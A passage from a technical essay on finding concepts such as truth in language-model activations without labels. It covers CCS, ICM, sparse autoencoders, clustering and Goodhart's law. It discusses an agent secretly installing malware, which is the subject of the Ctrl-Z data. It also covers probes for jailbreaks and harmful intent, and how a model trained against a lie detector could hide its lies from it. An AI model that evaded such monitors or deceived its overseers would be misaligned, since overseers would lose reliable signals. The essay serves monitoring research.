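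To sort by toxicity, a probe must detect whether "True" is attached to a toxic comment. This is the same kind of match as the one with Alice's opinion, although answering the question here doesn't require it.

Prompts do work in other settings. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) used ICM to infer how particular groups would answer survey questions, then used the inferred answers as examples in prompts that described the group. With Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy on new questions was 71.7% for countries' opinions and 81.9% for American political groups' opinions. Using the groups' real answers as examples gave 71.2% and 81.0%. Labels that were as accurate as ICM's but less coherent did about eight points worse on both.

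This is good evidence that coherence carries information beyond the accuracy of single labels. It also shows why coherence cannot identify truth on its own, since the same procedure recovers the views of both Democrats and Republicans. The group named determines which coherent set the search returns, but naming a group isn't always enough. Examples from ICM did not significantly improve predictions for Nigeria or Russia and made those for Brazil worse. On the smallest of the six models, OLMo-3-7B, they lowered performance on three of the four data sets.

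### Unbalanced data and questions without an answer

Someone looking for rare misconduct will have few or no examples of it. Canavan and colleagues therefore varied the share of correct solutions among the GSM8K training examples. Centring should remove the truth signal when the solutions are all correct or all incorrect. CCS and PCA did get much worse when all the solutions were correct, but when all were incorrect, both methods did as well as on balanced data or better.

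Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and give no explanation. How strongly the model represented a solution as true may have varied more among wrong solutions than among right ones. Centring removes only the average, so this variation would remain. The result does not carry over to more realistic data.

Those data, called Ctrl-Z, consist of sequences of ten computer commands from an AI agent that was either doing a task honestly or doing it while also trying to install malicious software. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method had an AUROC above 0.75 except the easy-to-hard probe, which doesn't use these sequences for training. It reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8B model. Performance was already poor on balanced data. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a blog version of the study, Canavan, Shrivastava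 and colleagues (2026) attribute this to salient features such as answer length, a distractor that nobody had deliberately added.

The last condition mixed maths solutions with political opinions that are neither correct nor incorrect. A good method should give opinions a middling score and keep extreme scores for the maths. Canavan and colleagues measured this by the share of the total variance that comes from the maths scores:

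relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_G − μ_P)²]

G stands for the maths scores, P for the scores of the political opinions, and μ for their averages. If half the maths scores are 1 and half are −1, and every opinion scores 0, the result is 1. If the opinions also score 1 or −1, the result is 0.5. On Llama 3.1 70B, the result was below 0.6 for every method, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths.

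The methods failed in different ways. CCS largely separated maths from politics, a difference more prominent than correctness. Bootstrapped prompting marked all the liberal answers as correct. Its repeated rounds probably contributed to this, because a slight bias towards liberal answers in the first round becomes a pattern in the examples, which the model then continues.

### Fine-tuning and stronger models

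These results come from two base models released in 2024, which answered without writing out their reasoning first. The tests with competing features used only the smaller model. Canavan and colleagues did not run ICM or any method that fine-tunes the model, so they did not establish whether ICM would follow politics on LIAR.

Some later work fills the gap on fine-tuning. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, studied reinforcement learning in which the reward comes from the model itself. In the main version, the model solves a maths problem several times and gets a reward for each solution that reaches the most common answer. Let *p* be the probability of that answer and β the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. The best response to the reward is then to change *p* to

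p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, three such updates take *p* from 0.40 to 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93. Real training moves only part of the way with each update, but it approaches the same endpoint as long as the most common answer stays the same. The formula doesn't depend on correctness, so training strengthens the most common answer equally whether it is right or wrong.

On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model, this training at first worked about as well as training on correct answers. Later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and the most stable settings only delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps. Other rewards had different distractors. Rewarding the probability of the whole text made answers too short, since every additional token lowers that probability, and rewarding low uncertainty per token led to repetition. But He and colleagues found no collapse with 128 training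 problems or fewer. In a test with 32 problems, the model improved on other benchmarks although nearly all the majority answers were wrong.

Canavan and colleagues also left out weak-to-strong methods, which train a strong model on labels from a weaker one. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, AI agents developed such methods on chat data. The best method closed 94% of the gap between weak and full supervision on new maths tasks but 47% on coding, and the second-best method made coding performance worse. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the best method produced no statistically significant improvement on Anthropic's production model.

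*Retrospective on my unsupervised elicitation challenge* describes an informal contest in April 2026 that tested prompting on Claude Opus 4.6, then a frontier model. The model got some accents wrong in an Ancient Greek exercise, although it placed them correctly when translating the same passage from English. Entrants who knew no Greek had to get it to produce the right answers. None of the twenty or so entries succeeded, and asking the model to check its work or choose the best of many attempts seemed to make things worse on average. The organiser suspected that the model was answering as an English-speaking learner would, but could not confirm it. Opus 4.7, released just over a week after the contest began, solved the exercise on the first attempt once its reasoning mode was on.

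Probes still have this problem on larger models, even when they are trained with labels. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, using data in which truth conflicted with a feature that usually accompanies it. In one set, the prompt asked for a sum with the answer in square brackets. The correct answer was in round brackets and a wrong one was in square brackets, so a probe that had learned to detect instruction-following would prefer the wrong answer. In the other two sets, truth conflicted with the likelihood of the text or with a character's stated belief. Each probe failed at least one of the three tests. The easy-to-hard approach faces the same risk, because in simple labelled examples the true statement is usually also the likely one.

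## Do sparse autoencoders and clustering have the same problem?

The searches described so far look for one direction or one set of labels, so they can find a prominent distractor instead of the target. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into thousands of directions, so it can include both. But its training criterion is also a proxy that doesn't refer to any particular concept. The criterion favours features with high variance, and the autoencoder can distort a concept even when it finds one. Clustering methods also favour high variance.

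### What a sparse autoencoder optimises

A network can represent more features than an activation has entries if it gives them slightly overlapping directions and only a few are present at a time. Researchers call this superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to undo it. Its encoder turns an activation *x* into a long list of numbers *z*, most of them zero and none negative. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation as a sum of learned directions *d*:

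x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Each direction and its number form a unit, which many papers call a latent. In an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, a model whose activations have 2,304 entries, there might be 73,728 units. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which favors having few active units, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Some designs limit the number of active units instead. TopK, for example, keeps only the *k* largest numbers in *z*.

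Neither term in a sparse autoencoder's loss measures whether its units match human concepts. Researchers hope that the sparsest accurate description of an activation also uses the network's own features. Training needs no labels, but to find the unit for a named concept, researchers must compare the units with labelled examples or have a language model describe the texts that activate each one.

### Frequent and strong features come first

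Suppose a feature is present in a fraction *p* of the activations, always with strength *a*, and its direction is at right angles to all the others. Without a unit for it, the average reconstruction error rises by *pa*². With a unit, the best value of *z* is *a* − λ/2, which minimises (*a* − *z*)² + λ*z*, and the total loss falls by

p(a − λ/2)²

Using a unit to represent a feature weaker than λ/2 therefore does not reduce the loss. If two features are equally strong, representing one that is present in 5% of activations reduces the loss fifty times as much as representing one that is present in 0.1%. When there are too few units for every feature, the loss is lowest if the autoencoder leaves out the rare and weak ones.

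Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested four sparse autoencoder designs on artificial activations whose true features were known. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them. The autoencoders also had 3,200 units, with a target of 20 active units per activation. A feature counted as recovered if some unit's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

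When the features' frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100, all four designs explained 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and almost all of those were among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The features had similar strengths, so the most frequent ones also had the most variance.

Frequency is only part of the explanation. When every feature was equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, a variant that applies the limit to a whole batch of activations, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 but still explained about 67% of the variance. Evidently, many sets of directions can give a fair reconstruction, so this is also a failure of identifiability. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likens it to the problem with disentangled representations and notes that two autoencoders trained on the same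 data may learn different directions.

Sparse autoencoders did better in earlier experiments on artificial data. According to *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), they generally found the true features in favourable conditions and failed in specific ways when features were nested. Korznikov and colleagues point out that such studies typically had only about twice as many features as dimensions, whereas theirs had 32 times as many.

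In real models, some units are active on more than 10% or even 50% of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that such units reflect real properties of the network, including a token's position in the text. Such a property may well be real and still be of no use to someone looking for truth. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, found many of these units hard to interpret. They traced the units to a penalty on the number of active units, which limits how often units are active on average but not how unevenly that activity is spread. The penalty is the same for one unit active on half of all tokens as for fifty units active on 1% each. Adding a penalty on squared frequencies removed most of the high-frequency units with little loss of reconstruction accuracy.

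### How sparsity makes gaps in a concept

The sparsity penalty can also damage a concept that has its own unit. Let *g* be a general feature, such as "starts with S", and *s* a specific one that never occurs without it, such as "is the word *short*". Their directions are at right angles and have length 1. The activation for most words starting with S contains *g*, and the activation for "short" contains *g* + *s*.

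An autoencoder could have one unit for each feature, with both active on "short". Or it could have a combined unit that points along *g* + *s*, and switch off the unit for *g* whenever the combined unit is active. The combined direction, scaled to length 1, is (*g* + *s*)/√2, so the combined unit needs a value of √2 ≈ 1.41 to rebuild the activation.

| Features present | L1 cost, separate units | L1 cost, combined unit |
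|---|---|---|
| *g* only | 1 | 1 |
| *g* and *s* | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1.41 |

Both solutions reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the one with the combined unit has a lower penalty, so training favours it. The unit for "starts with S" becomes a unit for "starts with S, except *short*". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) called this effect "feature absorption", because the specific unit absorbs the general feature.

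Chanin and colleagues proved that the penalty falls steadily as absorption increases. Let δ be the share of *g* that the specific unit absorbs, from 0 to 1. On "short", the unit for *g* then has the value 1 − δ, and the specific unit has the direction *s* + δ*g* and the value 1. The penalty is 2 − δ, which falls from 2 to 1. Their proof lets the specific unit's direction grow longer than 1. Autoencoders conventionally keep every direction at length 1, as *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) notes, since they could otherwise lower the penalty just by making directions longer and values smaller. With that rule, the penalty is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which also falls steadily, from 2 to 1.41.

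They then trained a small autoencoder on artificial data with four features. When the features occurred independently, it recovered all four. Absorption appeared when a specific feature, present in 5% of the data, occurred only together with a general one, present in 25%. At these frequencies, absorption lowers the two features' average L1 penalty by only about a tenth, from 0.30 to about 0.27. A weaker form remained when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time.

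Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model using the first letters of words, which are easy to label correctly. One autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B had a unit that seemed to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score was 0.81 out of 1, a measure that combines how many of its detections are right with how many cases it catches. But on "short", which an ordinary labelled probe classified correctly, this unit was inactive and a unit for the word "short" was active instead. The "short" unit's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's direction as the main unit's was, but its value was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Switching off the "short" unit greatly weakened the model's tendency to name the right letter.

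No autoencoder matched the labelled probe on this task, and absorption occurred in every one tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. It was more common in autoencoders with more units or fewer active units. Spelling is an extreme case because a word's identity always determines its first letter, so any unit for a particular word can absorb the first-letter feature. Absorption may be less common for other concepts, but the same argument applies wherever one feature implies another. For example, a unit for deception could be inactive on phishing emails if the autoencoder also had a unit for phishing emails.

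This differs from finding Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment, because the unit tracks the intended concept in most cases. It misses the cases for which a more specific unit exists. A researcher who reads only the texts that activate the unit most strongly will see nothing wrong.

Newer designs are meant to prevent absorption. Matryoshka autoencoders learn nested sets of units, from general to specific, and Smith and colleagues considered them substantially better at avoiding absorption. *Tree SAE* (2026) learns explicit links between general and specific features. *HiPACE* (2026) derives a bound that predicted where absorption would occur in a large set of artificial tests. But in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, Matryoshka was among the three designs that recovered few of the true features, so fixing absorption does not by itself solve the problem of rare features.

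### Meaningful units from random networks

Researchers often judge autoencoders by how easily a language model can describe their units. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether good scores show that an autoencoder has found something the network learned. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described each sampled unit from texts that activated it, then tried to recognise other such texts using the description.

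In many settings, especially with the larger models, random and trained networks had similar scores. The scores were near chance only in a control where the same token received a different random vector each time it appeared. Random networks probably score similarly to trained ones because text already has a sparse structure, since any given word is rare, and a random network preserves some of it.

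However, units in random networks tended to respond to one token or a few at every depth, while those in trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that these scores aren't enough to show that autoencoders found what networks learn, and don't claim that autoencoders miss it.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version the decoder's directions were random and fixed, in another the encoder's were, and in a "soft-frozen" version the decoder's directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The headline results look damaging:

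| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of unit descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one unit | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The comparison is less damaging than it looks in the table. The 0.79 for variance explained comes from the soft-frozen version, where a direction can turn by 37 degrees and still have a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point. That turn can give it a similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was at right angles to its starting point. Two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so soft-frozen directions can still learn a lot. With fully fixed directions, variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62.

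The result for detecting concepts is harder to dismiss, because even with fully fixed directions, the best single unit scored 0.70 in one setting, the same as in a fully trained autoencoder. Among tens of thousands of units, some will match a concept's labels fairly well by chance. A researcher who uses those labels to pick the best unit may wrongly conclude that the autoencoder isolated the concept.

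### Comparisons with labelled probes

If an autoencoder's units correspond to real concepts, a probe that reads a few of them should need less data and be less likely to pick up accidental patterns than one that reads the whole activation. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they used labels to select the 16 or 128 units that differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on those units. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression on the activations.

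They tested whether adding autoencoder probes to the options would help a researcher who chose the best method for each task on validation data. With plentiful, balanced data, adding them slightly lowered average performance. With few examples or unbalanced classes, there was no average gain. When some labels were wrong or the test data differed from the training data, they compared an autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression and again found no advantage. Autoencoder probes beat the ordinary methods on only 2.2% of the data sets.

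A unit can be too narrow to detect a concept across languages. For example, one that seemed to detect mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations, and it was not active at all on the French phrase for "living room".

Smith and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful intent in requests to a chat model. They used some data sets and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, for training and others for testing. A linear probe on the model's activations reached an AUROC above 0.999 on the new data. No probe on a single sparse autoencoder unit fit even the training data well. Probes on about 20 units did, but they were less accurate than the linear probe on the new data. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of that gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions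 also scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower in AUROC on new data, so the reconstructions had lost some of the relevant information.

The linear probe was almost perfect, so the autoencoders could at best have tied with it. Smith and colleagues had also used autoencoder units to clean the data, which helped the linear probe. Harmful intent may not be a single feature in the model, and if it isn't, even a perfect autoencoder would have no unit for it. A probe trained on labelled data can combine many features to detect whatever the labels describe. Still, the team lowered the priority of autoencoder research after this and similar results.

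These tests used models from 2024, but a more recent result is consistent with them. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) changed the training objective to keep more of the information that probes use, and found no gain on 113 labelled tasks when probes could use up to five units. This was a small trial, with one pair of autoencoders on a small Pythia model. The pattern also appears in a physics model for neutrino data. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicted errors in the reconstructed angle with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single unit passed the validation tests for that property.

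All these comparisons used labels to choose autoencoder units. Without labels, a researcher would have to rely on the units' descriptions, which can be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a unit that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, although its automatically generated description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

### Finding concepts that nobody asked for

A method that is poor at locating a named concept may still be good at suggesting concepts that a researcher hadn't thought of. *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts* (Peng et al., 2025), cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), makes this case in its title. When the aim is discovery, missing some features matters less, and a bias toward prominent ones can help.

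The best examples are distractors, such as a unit that responded to question marks. Smith and colleagues noticed that it was one of the units that best separated harmful from harmless requests, because only the harmless data set contained questions. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a punctuation unit distinguished ChatGPT's text from human text with an AUROC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT samples more often ended in a full stop. A label-free search on either study's data could easily have returned the distractor.

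Kantamneni and colleagues also found a unit that responded to ungrammatical sentences in CoLA, a standard data set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. The unit often disagreed with the labels, many of which turned out to be wrong. A majority vote of three language models contradicted 25% of the labels. On the sentences with contradicted labels, the single unit did better than a probe with 128 units, which did much better than an ordinary probe. The labels had helped to select the unit but had not shaped its direction, so it had less opportunity to learn their mistakes. Researchers hope for this kind of benefit from label-free methods in general.

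Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results without an autoencoder by running an ordinary probe on a large collection of text and looking at which text activated it most. This method requires existing labels for the two groups and gives only one direction, whereas an autoencoder can suggest several separate differences.

### Clustering differences between activations

Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne (2025), in *The Deleuzian Representation Hypothesis*, propose a simpler way to find many concepts at once. They define a concept as a difference that recurs between activations, and find such differences as follows:

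1. Pair the inputs at random, using each once on either side of the subtraction.
2. Subtract one activation from the other in each pair.
3. Sort the differences into a chosen number of clusters with k-means, usually 6,144.
4. Use the centre of each cluster as the direction of a concept.

Clustering the differences between random pairs doesn't require reconstructing activations. But random pairs lack the main advantage of contrast pairs, which is that most features cancel. The difference between the activations of two unrelated texts has twice the variance of a single activation along every direction, so the most prominent features remain the most prominent after subtraction. K-means also uses squared distances, which gives large differences the most influence.

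Plain k-means clustering has this problem. Cornet and colleagues used it to extract 6,144 concepts from DeBERTa, but the concepts had an effective rank (roughly the number of independent directions they cover) of only 5.65. They attribute this to directions along which activations are near zero for most inputs and very large for a few. To reduce the influence of these directions, they divide each difference's weight by its skewness, the average of ((X − mean)/σ)³, where X is the projection of an activation onto the difference and σ is the standard deviation of X. This raised the effective rank to 182.

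The correction itself favors features that split the inputs evenly. A feature with one fixed strength that is present in 1% of inputs has a skewness of about 10, so its weight falls to a tenth. A feature that splits the inputs in half has a skewness near zero and gets a very large weight. The opinions and words that Farquhar and colleagues planted split the inputs in half. Cornet and colleagues did not test planted features, so it is unclear whether the weighting would make such distractors more dominant.

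In their tests, clustering did better than the autoencoders overall. The tests covered 874 labelled attributes of images, texts and sounds, grouped into 20 tasks. For each attribute, the researchers used labels to find the single direction that predicted it best. Clustering came first on 13 tasks, with an average rank of 1.65 against 2.65 for TopK, the next best method. It also gave fairly similar concepts from different random starts.

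It did less well on the sentiment of film reviews, the target in many of the experiments with planted distractors. The figures below are prediction losses, where lower is better and always answering 50% gives 0.693:

| Method | BART | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering of differences | 0.597 | 0.685 |
| Best autoencoder | 0.555 | 0.684 |
| Method trained with labels | 0.347 | 0.639 |

On DeBERTa, even the labelled method did only slightly better than guessing, so the activations may have contained little usable information about sentiment. On BART, the activations clearly contained that information, and nobody had planted a distractor. Yet even when labels were used to choose the best of 6,144 directions from either unsupervised method, that direction was much worse than one trained on the labels.

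## Which forms of Goodhart's law does this failure involve?

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a pattern found in statistics tends to break down once someone tries to use it for control. Most people know the law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." If a search optimises a proxy for truth and returns Alice's opinion, the law applies only if the optimisation itself broke the link between proxy and goal. Some concept searches fail in this way, but in others the proxy never favoured the concept.

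Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimisation can break the link. They build on *Goodhart Taxonomy*, an earlier post by Garrabrant that illustrates each with height and basketball:

| Variant | What goes wrong | Basketball example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high proxy also selects for the error in it | A random seven-footer is probably worse than the best player, who is 6′3″ |
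| Extremal | The usual relationship fails at extreme values | The tallest person on record, at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk |
| Causal | Changing the proxy does not change the goal | Practising basketball does not make anyone taller |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the choice of proxy | Aspiring professionals lie about their height |

Neither work discusses searches for concepts inside a network, so this section infers from their definitions how they apply. In a concept search, the goal G is how well a candidate direction matches the target concept. The proxy M is the direction's score on the search criterion, where a lower CCS loss means a higher score.

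### Selecting for error along with the concept

Suppose a candidate's score is M = G + error, where G follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error is independent of G with standard deviation 0.5. The variance of M is then 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, of which G contributes 1/1.25 = 80%. A candidate's expected G is 80% of its score, so a candidate that scores 2 has an expected G of 1.6 and an expected error of 0.4.

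Selecting more strictly on M still helps. The best-scoring of ten candidates has an average M of 1.72 and an average G of 1.38. With a hundred candidates, these rise to 2.80 and 2.24. Selecting on G directly would do somewhat better, with average G values of 1.54 and 2.51, but M is still a useful proxy. *Goodhart Taxonomy* calls the regressional variant the most benign of the four and the hardest to avoid. It recommends choosing the candidate with the highest score anyway, but expecting its true value to be lower than the score suggests.

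Keeping the best of several CCS runs is a selection of this kind, and researchers still do it. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements by language models, trains CCS from ten starting points and keeps the probe with the lowest loss. Results for probes trained with labels suggest that this gains little. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) trained each type of probe from 100 random seeds and picked the seed with the lowest loss on validation data. On test data, the chosen seed's loss was lower than the median seed's by 0.008 on average, and by no more than 0.003 for half of the probe types. Another seed often did much better on the test data. CCS has no labels for validation, so its loss is probably a less reliable guide.

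The error in this model is random, but a prominent distractor affects scores systematically. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a related case, in which the metric depends on both the goal and a second factor that its user has ignored. In a concept search, that factor is salience. A direction can score well because it matches the concept or because the activations vary widely along it. If salience varied randomly across the candidates, it would only add to the error. But if one distractor is far more salient than everything else, the top-scoring candidates will be the ones that track it, and stricter selection will make the match to the concept worse.

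### When the relationship fails at the optimum

Extremal Goodhart covers such reversals. The proxy may follow the goal among ordinary candidates but not among those with extreme scores. Manheim and Garrabrant say this can happen because the proxy is a simplification that is accurate only within the usual range, or because different rules apply beyond that range.

The consistency loss in CCS fits this description when used alone. It is informative for comparing directions with similar variance, but directions with hardly any variance can have the lowest loss, so CCS also needs the confidence loss.

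*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) measured a clear case in sparse autoencoders. The paper generated artificial activations from 50 known features, with about 11 present at a time, and trained an autoencoder that could use only 5 units at a time. The autoencoder learned the wrong features but reached a mean squared error of 2.73, while one built from the true features, with the same limit of 5, had an error of 4.88. The wrong features therefore scored much better on the measure that training optimises.

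Two features are enough to show why. Let *a* and *b* be at right angles with length 1, with one unit for each, and allow only one active unit at a time. Keep the unit for *b* fixed, and consider inputs of which half contain *a* alone and half contain both. A unit pointing exactly along *a* rebuilds the former perfectly and misses *b* in the latter, for an average error of 0.5. If the unit tilts towards *b* by an angle θ, and always takes the best value, the average error is

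½ [sin²θ + (1 − sin 2θ)]

For small angles, the first term grows with the square of θ while the second falls in proportion to θ, so any slight tilt reduces the error. The error is lowest, at 0.19, when θ is about 32 degrees. At that angle, the unit responds to a mixture of the two features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved that when the limit is too low, the true features are not a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from them even if it starts there. Raising the limit from 2 to the correct 11 during training did not fully undo the damage, whereas lowering it from 20 to 11 let the autoencoder find the true features. An autoencoder with the correct limit from the start learned all the features, so the failure comes from the combination of criterion and limit.

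*Goodhart Taxonomy* also counts many cases of overfitting as extremal Goodhart, and CCS does overfit. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, a set of follow-up experiments on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, reports that the CCS loss on new questions was sometimes above 0.2, which is the loss of a probe that always outputs 0.4. Accuracy still stayed high, because the probes were usually more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

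### Predicting a concept and changing it

Two quantities can be correlated because they share a cause. If Alice and the model both judge a review from its wording, a direction for agreement with Alice will predict whether the attached answer is correct, without representing correctness. Despite the shared cause, choosing that direction isn't causal Goodhart, because it doesn't change the network, and *Goodhart Taxonomy* points out that the causal form disappears when one only selects and does not intervene. Manheim and Garrabrant accordingly class selection that ignores a shared cause as regressional or extremal.

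The causal form appears when a researcher uses the direction to change the model, for example by adding a multiple of it to the activations. Moving the activations along the direction for agreement with Alice may not change what the model represents as true, even if that direction previously predicted truth well.

Even a direction that reads the right concept perfectly may be the wrong one to push. Schouten and Bloem separate two meanings of "the direction of a feature": the direction that best separates its two values, and the direction along which an activation must move to switch from one value to the other. Suppose a concept *c* contributes (*c*, 0) to an activation and another feature *o* contributes (*o*, *o*), so that the activation is

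(*c* + *o*, *o*)

Subtracting the second entry from the first gives *c* exactly, so the separating direction is (1, −1). But changing *c* from −1 to +1 means adding (2, 0). A push along (1, −1) also raises *c* by 2, but it lowers *o* by 1. The two directions are the same if the other feature is at right angles to the concept. CCS looks for the separating direction, so low loss and high accuracy are weak evidence about the effect of an intervention.

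### When the model responds to the search

A network with fixed weights does not react to a probe, so analysing its stored activations does not involve the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. Goodhart, by contrast, studied people who adjust their behaviour to a policy, and *Goodhart Taxonomy* describes the adversarial form as the main mechanism behind his original law.

Adversarial Goodhart becomes relevant if developers use a probe's output to train the model. Suppose they penalise a model whenever a lie detector gives it a high score. The penalty falls if the model lies less, but it also falls if the model's activations change so that the detector no longer registers the lies. Manheim and Garrabrant compare incentives of this kind to the story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras.

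This failure can happen even if the model has no aims of its own. It is then closer to metric manipulation, a causal variant of Goodhart's law, as when someone raises a student's grades without teaching the student anything. It would be fully adversarial if the model anticipated the detector and arranged its activations to serve a different goal. High accuracy measured before either kind of pressure exists is weak evidence of accuracy afterwards.

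### When the criterion cannot choose

In all four variants, the proxy is informative until someone optimises it. In the theorems on CCS, however, truth and an arbitrary labelling satisfy the loss equally well. Farquhar and colleagues call the resulting classifier "under-specified". Better optimisation cannot separate two probes with the same loss, and it does not break a link between low loss and truth, because the loss was never lower for truth than for the arbitrary labelling.

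In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) define underspecification for models trained with labels. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind, though these may behave very differently elsewhere. They contrast this with structural failures, in which the predictor that scores best on the criterion has to use the wrong feature. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. Retraining such a network from another random seed should reproduce the defect, whereas retraining with an underspecified procedure may produce a different defect or none.

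By this standard, the experiment with random words shows a sign of underspecification, because CCS runs that differed only in their starting point split into two groups. Underspecification can also occur without a split. In the experiment with Alice's stated opinion, the runs on Chinchilla did not split, although the theorems apply there too. Something other than the loss, such as a preference for salient directions during training, can lead every run to the same solution even when others have equal loss.

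*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* shows how many candidates there can be by running CCS repeatedly, requiring each new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. On UnifiedQA, with one probe trained on all the data sets together, removing the first direction lowered accuracy only from 92% to 91%. Average accuracy had declined only slightly after twenty rounds. Even untrained probes with random weights averaged 75% on some easy data sets, partly because the evaluation always uses whichever of the two readings is more accurate.

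One of the developers of CCS replied that twenty perpendicular directions might all sort the questions the same way, which would make them equivalent for most purposes. This is a fair objection, because the ambiguity is harmful only where the directions sort questions differently, and all of these did well on questions with known answers. They could still diverge on questions where the truth differs from, for example, common belief.

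### Does a lower loss make the match worse?

Researchers can tell these failures apart by training many probes on labelled data and recording the loss and accuracy of each. If accuracy falls as the loss improves, the search has a Goodhart problem that more optimisation will make worse. If probes with equal losses differ widely in accuracy, the criterion is underspecified. If accuracy improves with the loss but by less than expected, the error is only regressional.

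The earlier example with two features shows that the diagnosis can depend on a detail of the set-up. There, truth *t* and agreement with Alice *s* were independent, and the activations were (*t*, 2*s*) and −(*t*, 2*s*). Take a probe of length 1 without an offset, and turn it gradually from the truth direction towards the direction for Alice:

| Angle from truth | CCS loss | Accuracy on truth |
|---|---|---|
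| 0° | 0.072 | 100% |
| 15° | 0.093 | 100% |
| 45° | 0.060 | 50% |
| 90° | 0.014 | 50% |

This failure is an example of extremal Goodhart. Near the truth direction, a lower loss means a better match, so training that starts there and takes small steps will stay there. But the probe with the lowest loss overall ignores truth, so a more thorough search gives a worse result.

If the probe's length is not fixed, as in ordinary CCS, the lowest attainable loss is the same for every angle in the table, so the same distractor in the same activations becomes a case of underspecification. With PCA on contrast differences, the distractor still scores better than the concept, much as mixed features give the autoencoder a lower error.

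Stopping early or limiting the optimisation can help if the match between the search objective and the concept worsens only near the optimum. It cannot identify the right feature when several score equally well, because that requires more information about the concept.

### Useless and harmful over-optimisation

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) trace the severity of Goodhart effects to the tail of the error, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare. They write M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the error, then check whether M and G are still correlated among the candidates with the highest M. They call the effect weak Goodhart if the correlation is near zero, which makes further optimisation useless, and strong Goodhart if it is negative, which makes further optimisation harmful.

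A simplified version shows how the tail matters. Suppose half of all candidates match the concept (G = 1), the rest do not (G = 0), and the error is independent of G. To reach a score of *m*, a matching candidate needs an error of at least *m* − 1 and any other needs at least *m*. The ratio of those two probabilities gives the odds that a candidate with such a score matches:

| Score of at least | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
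|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 5.7 to 1 |
| 5 | 110 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
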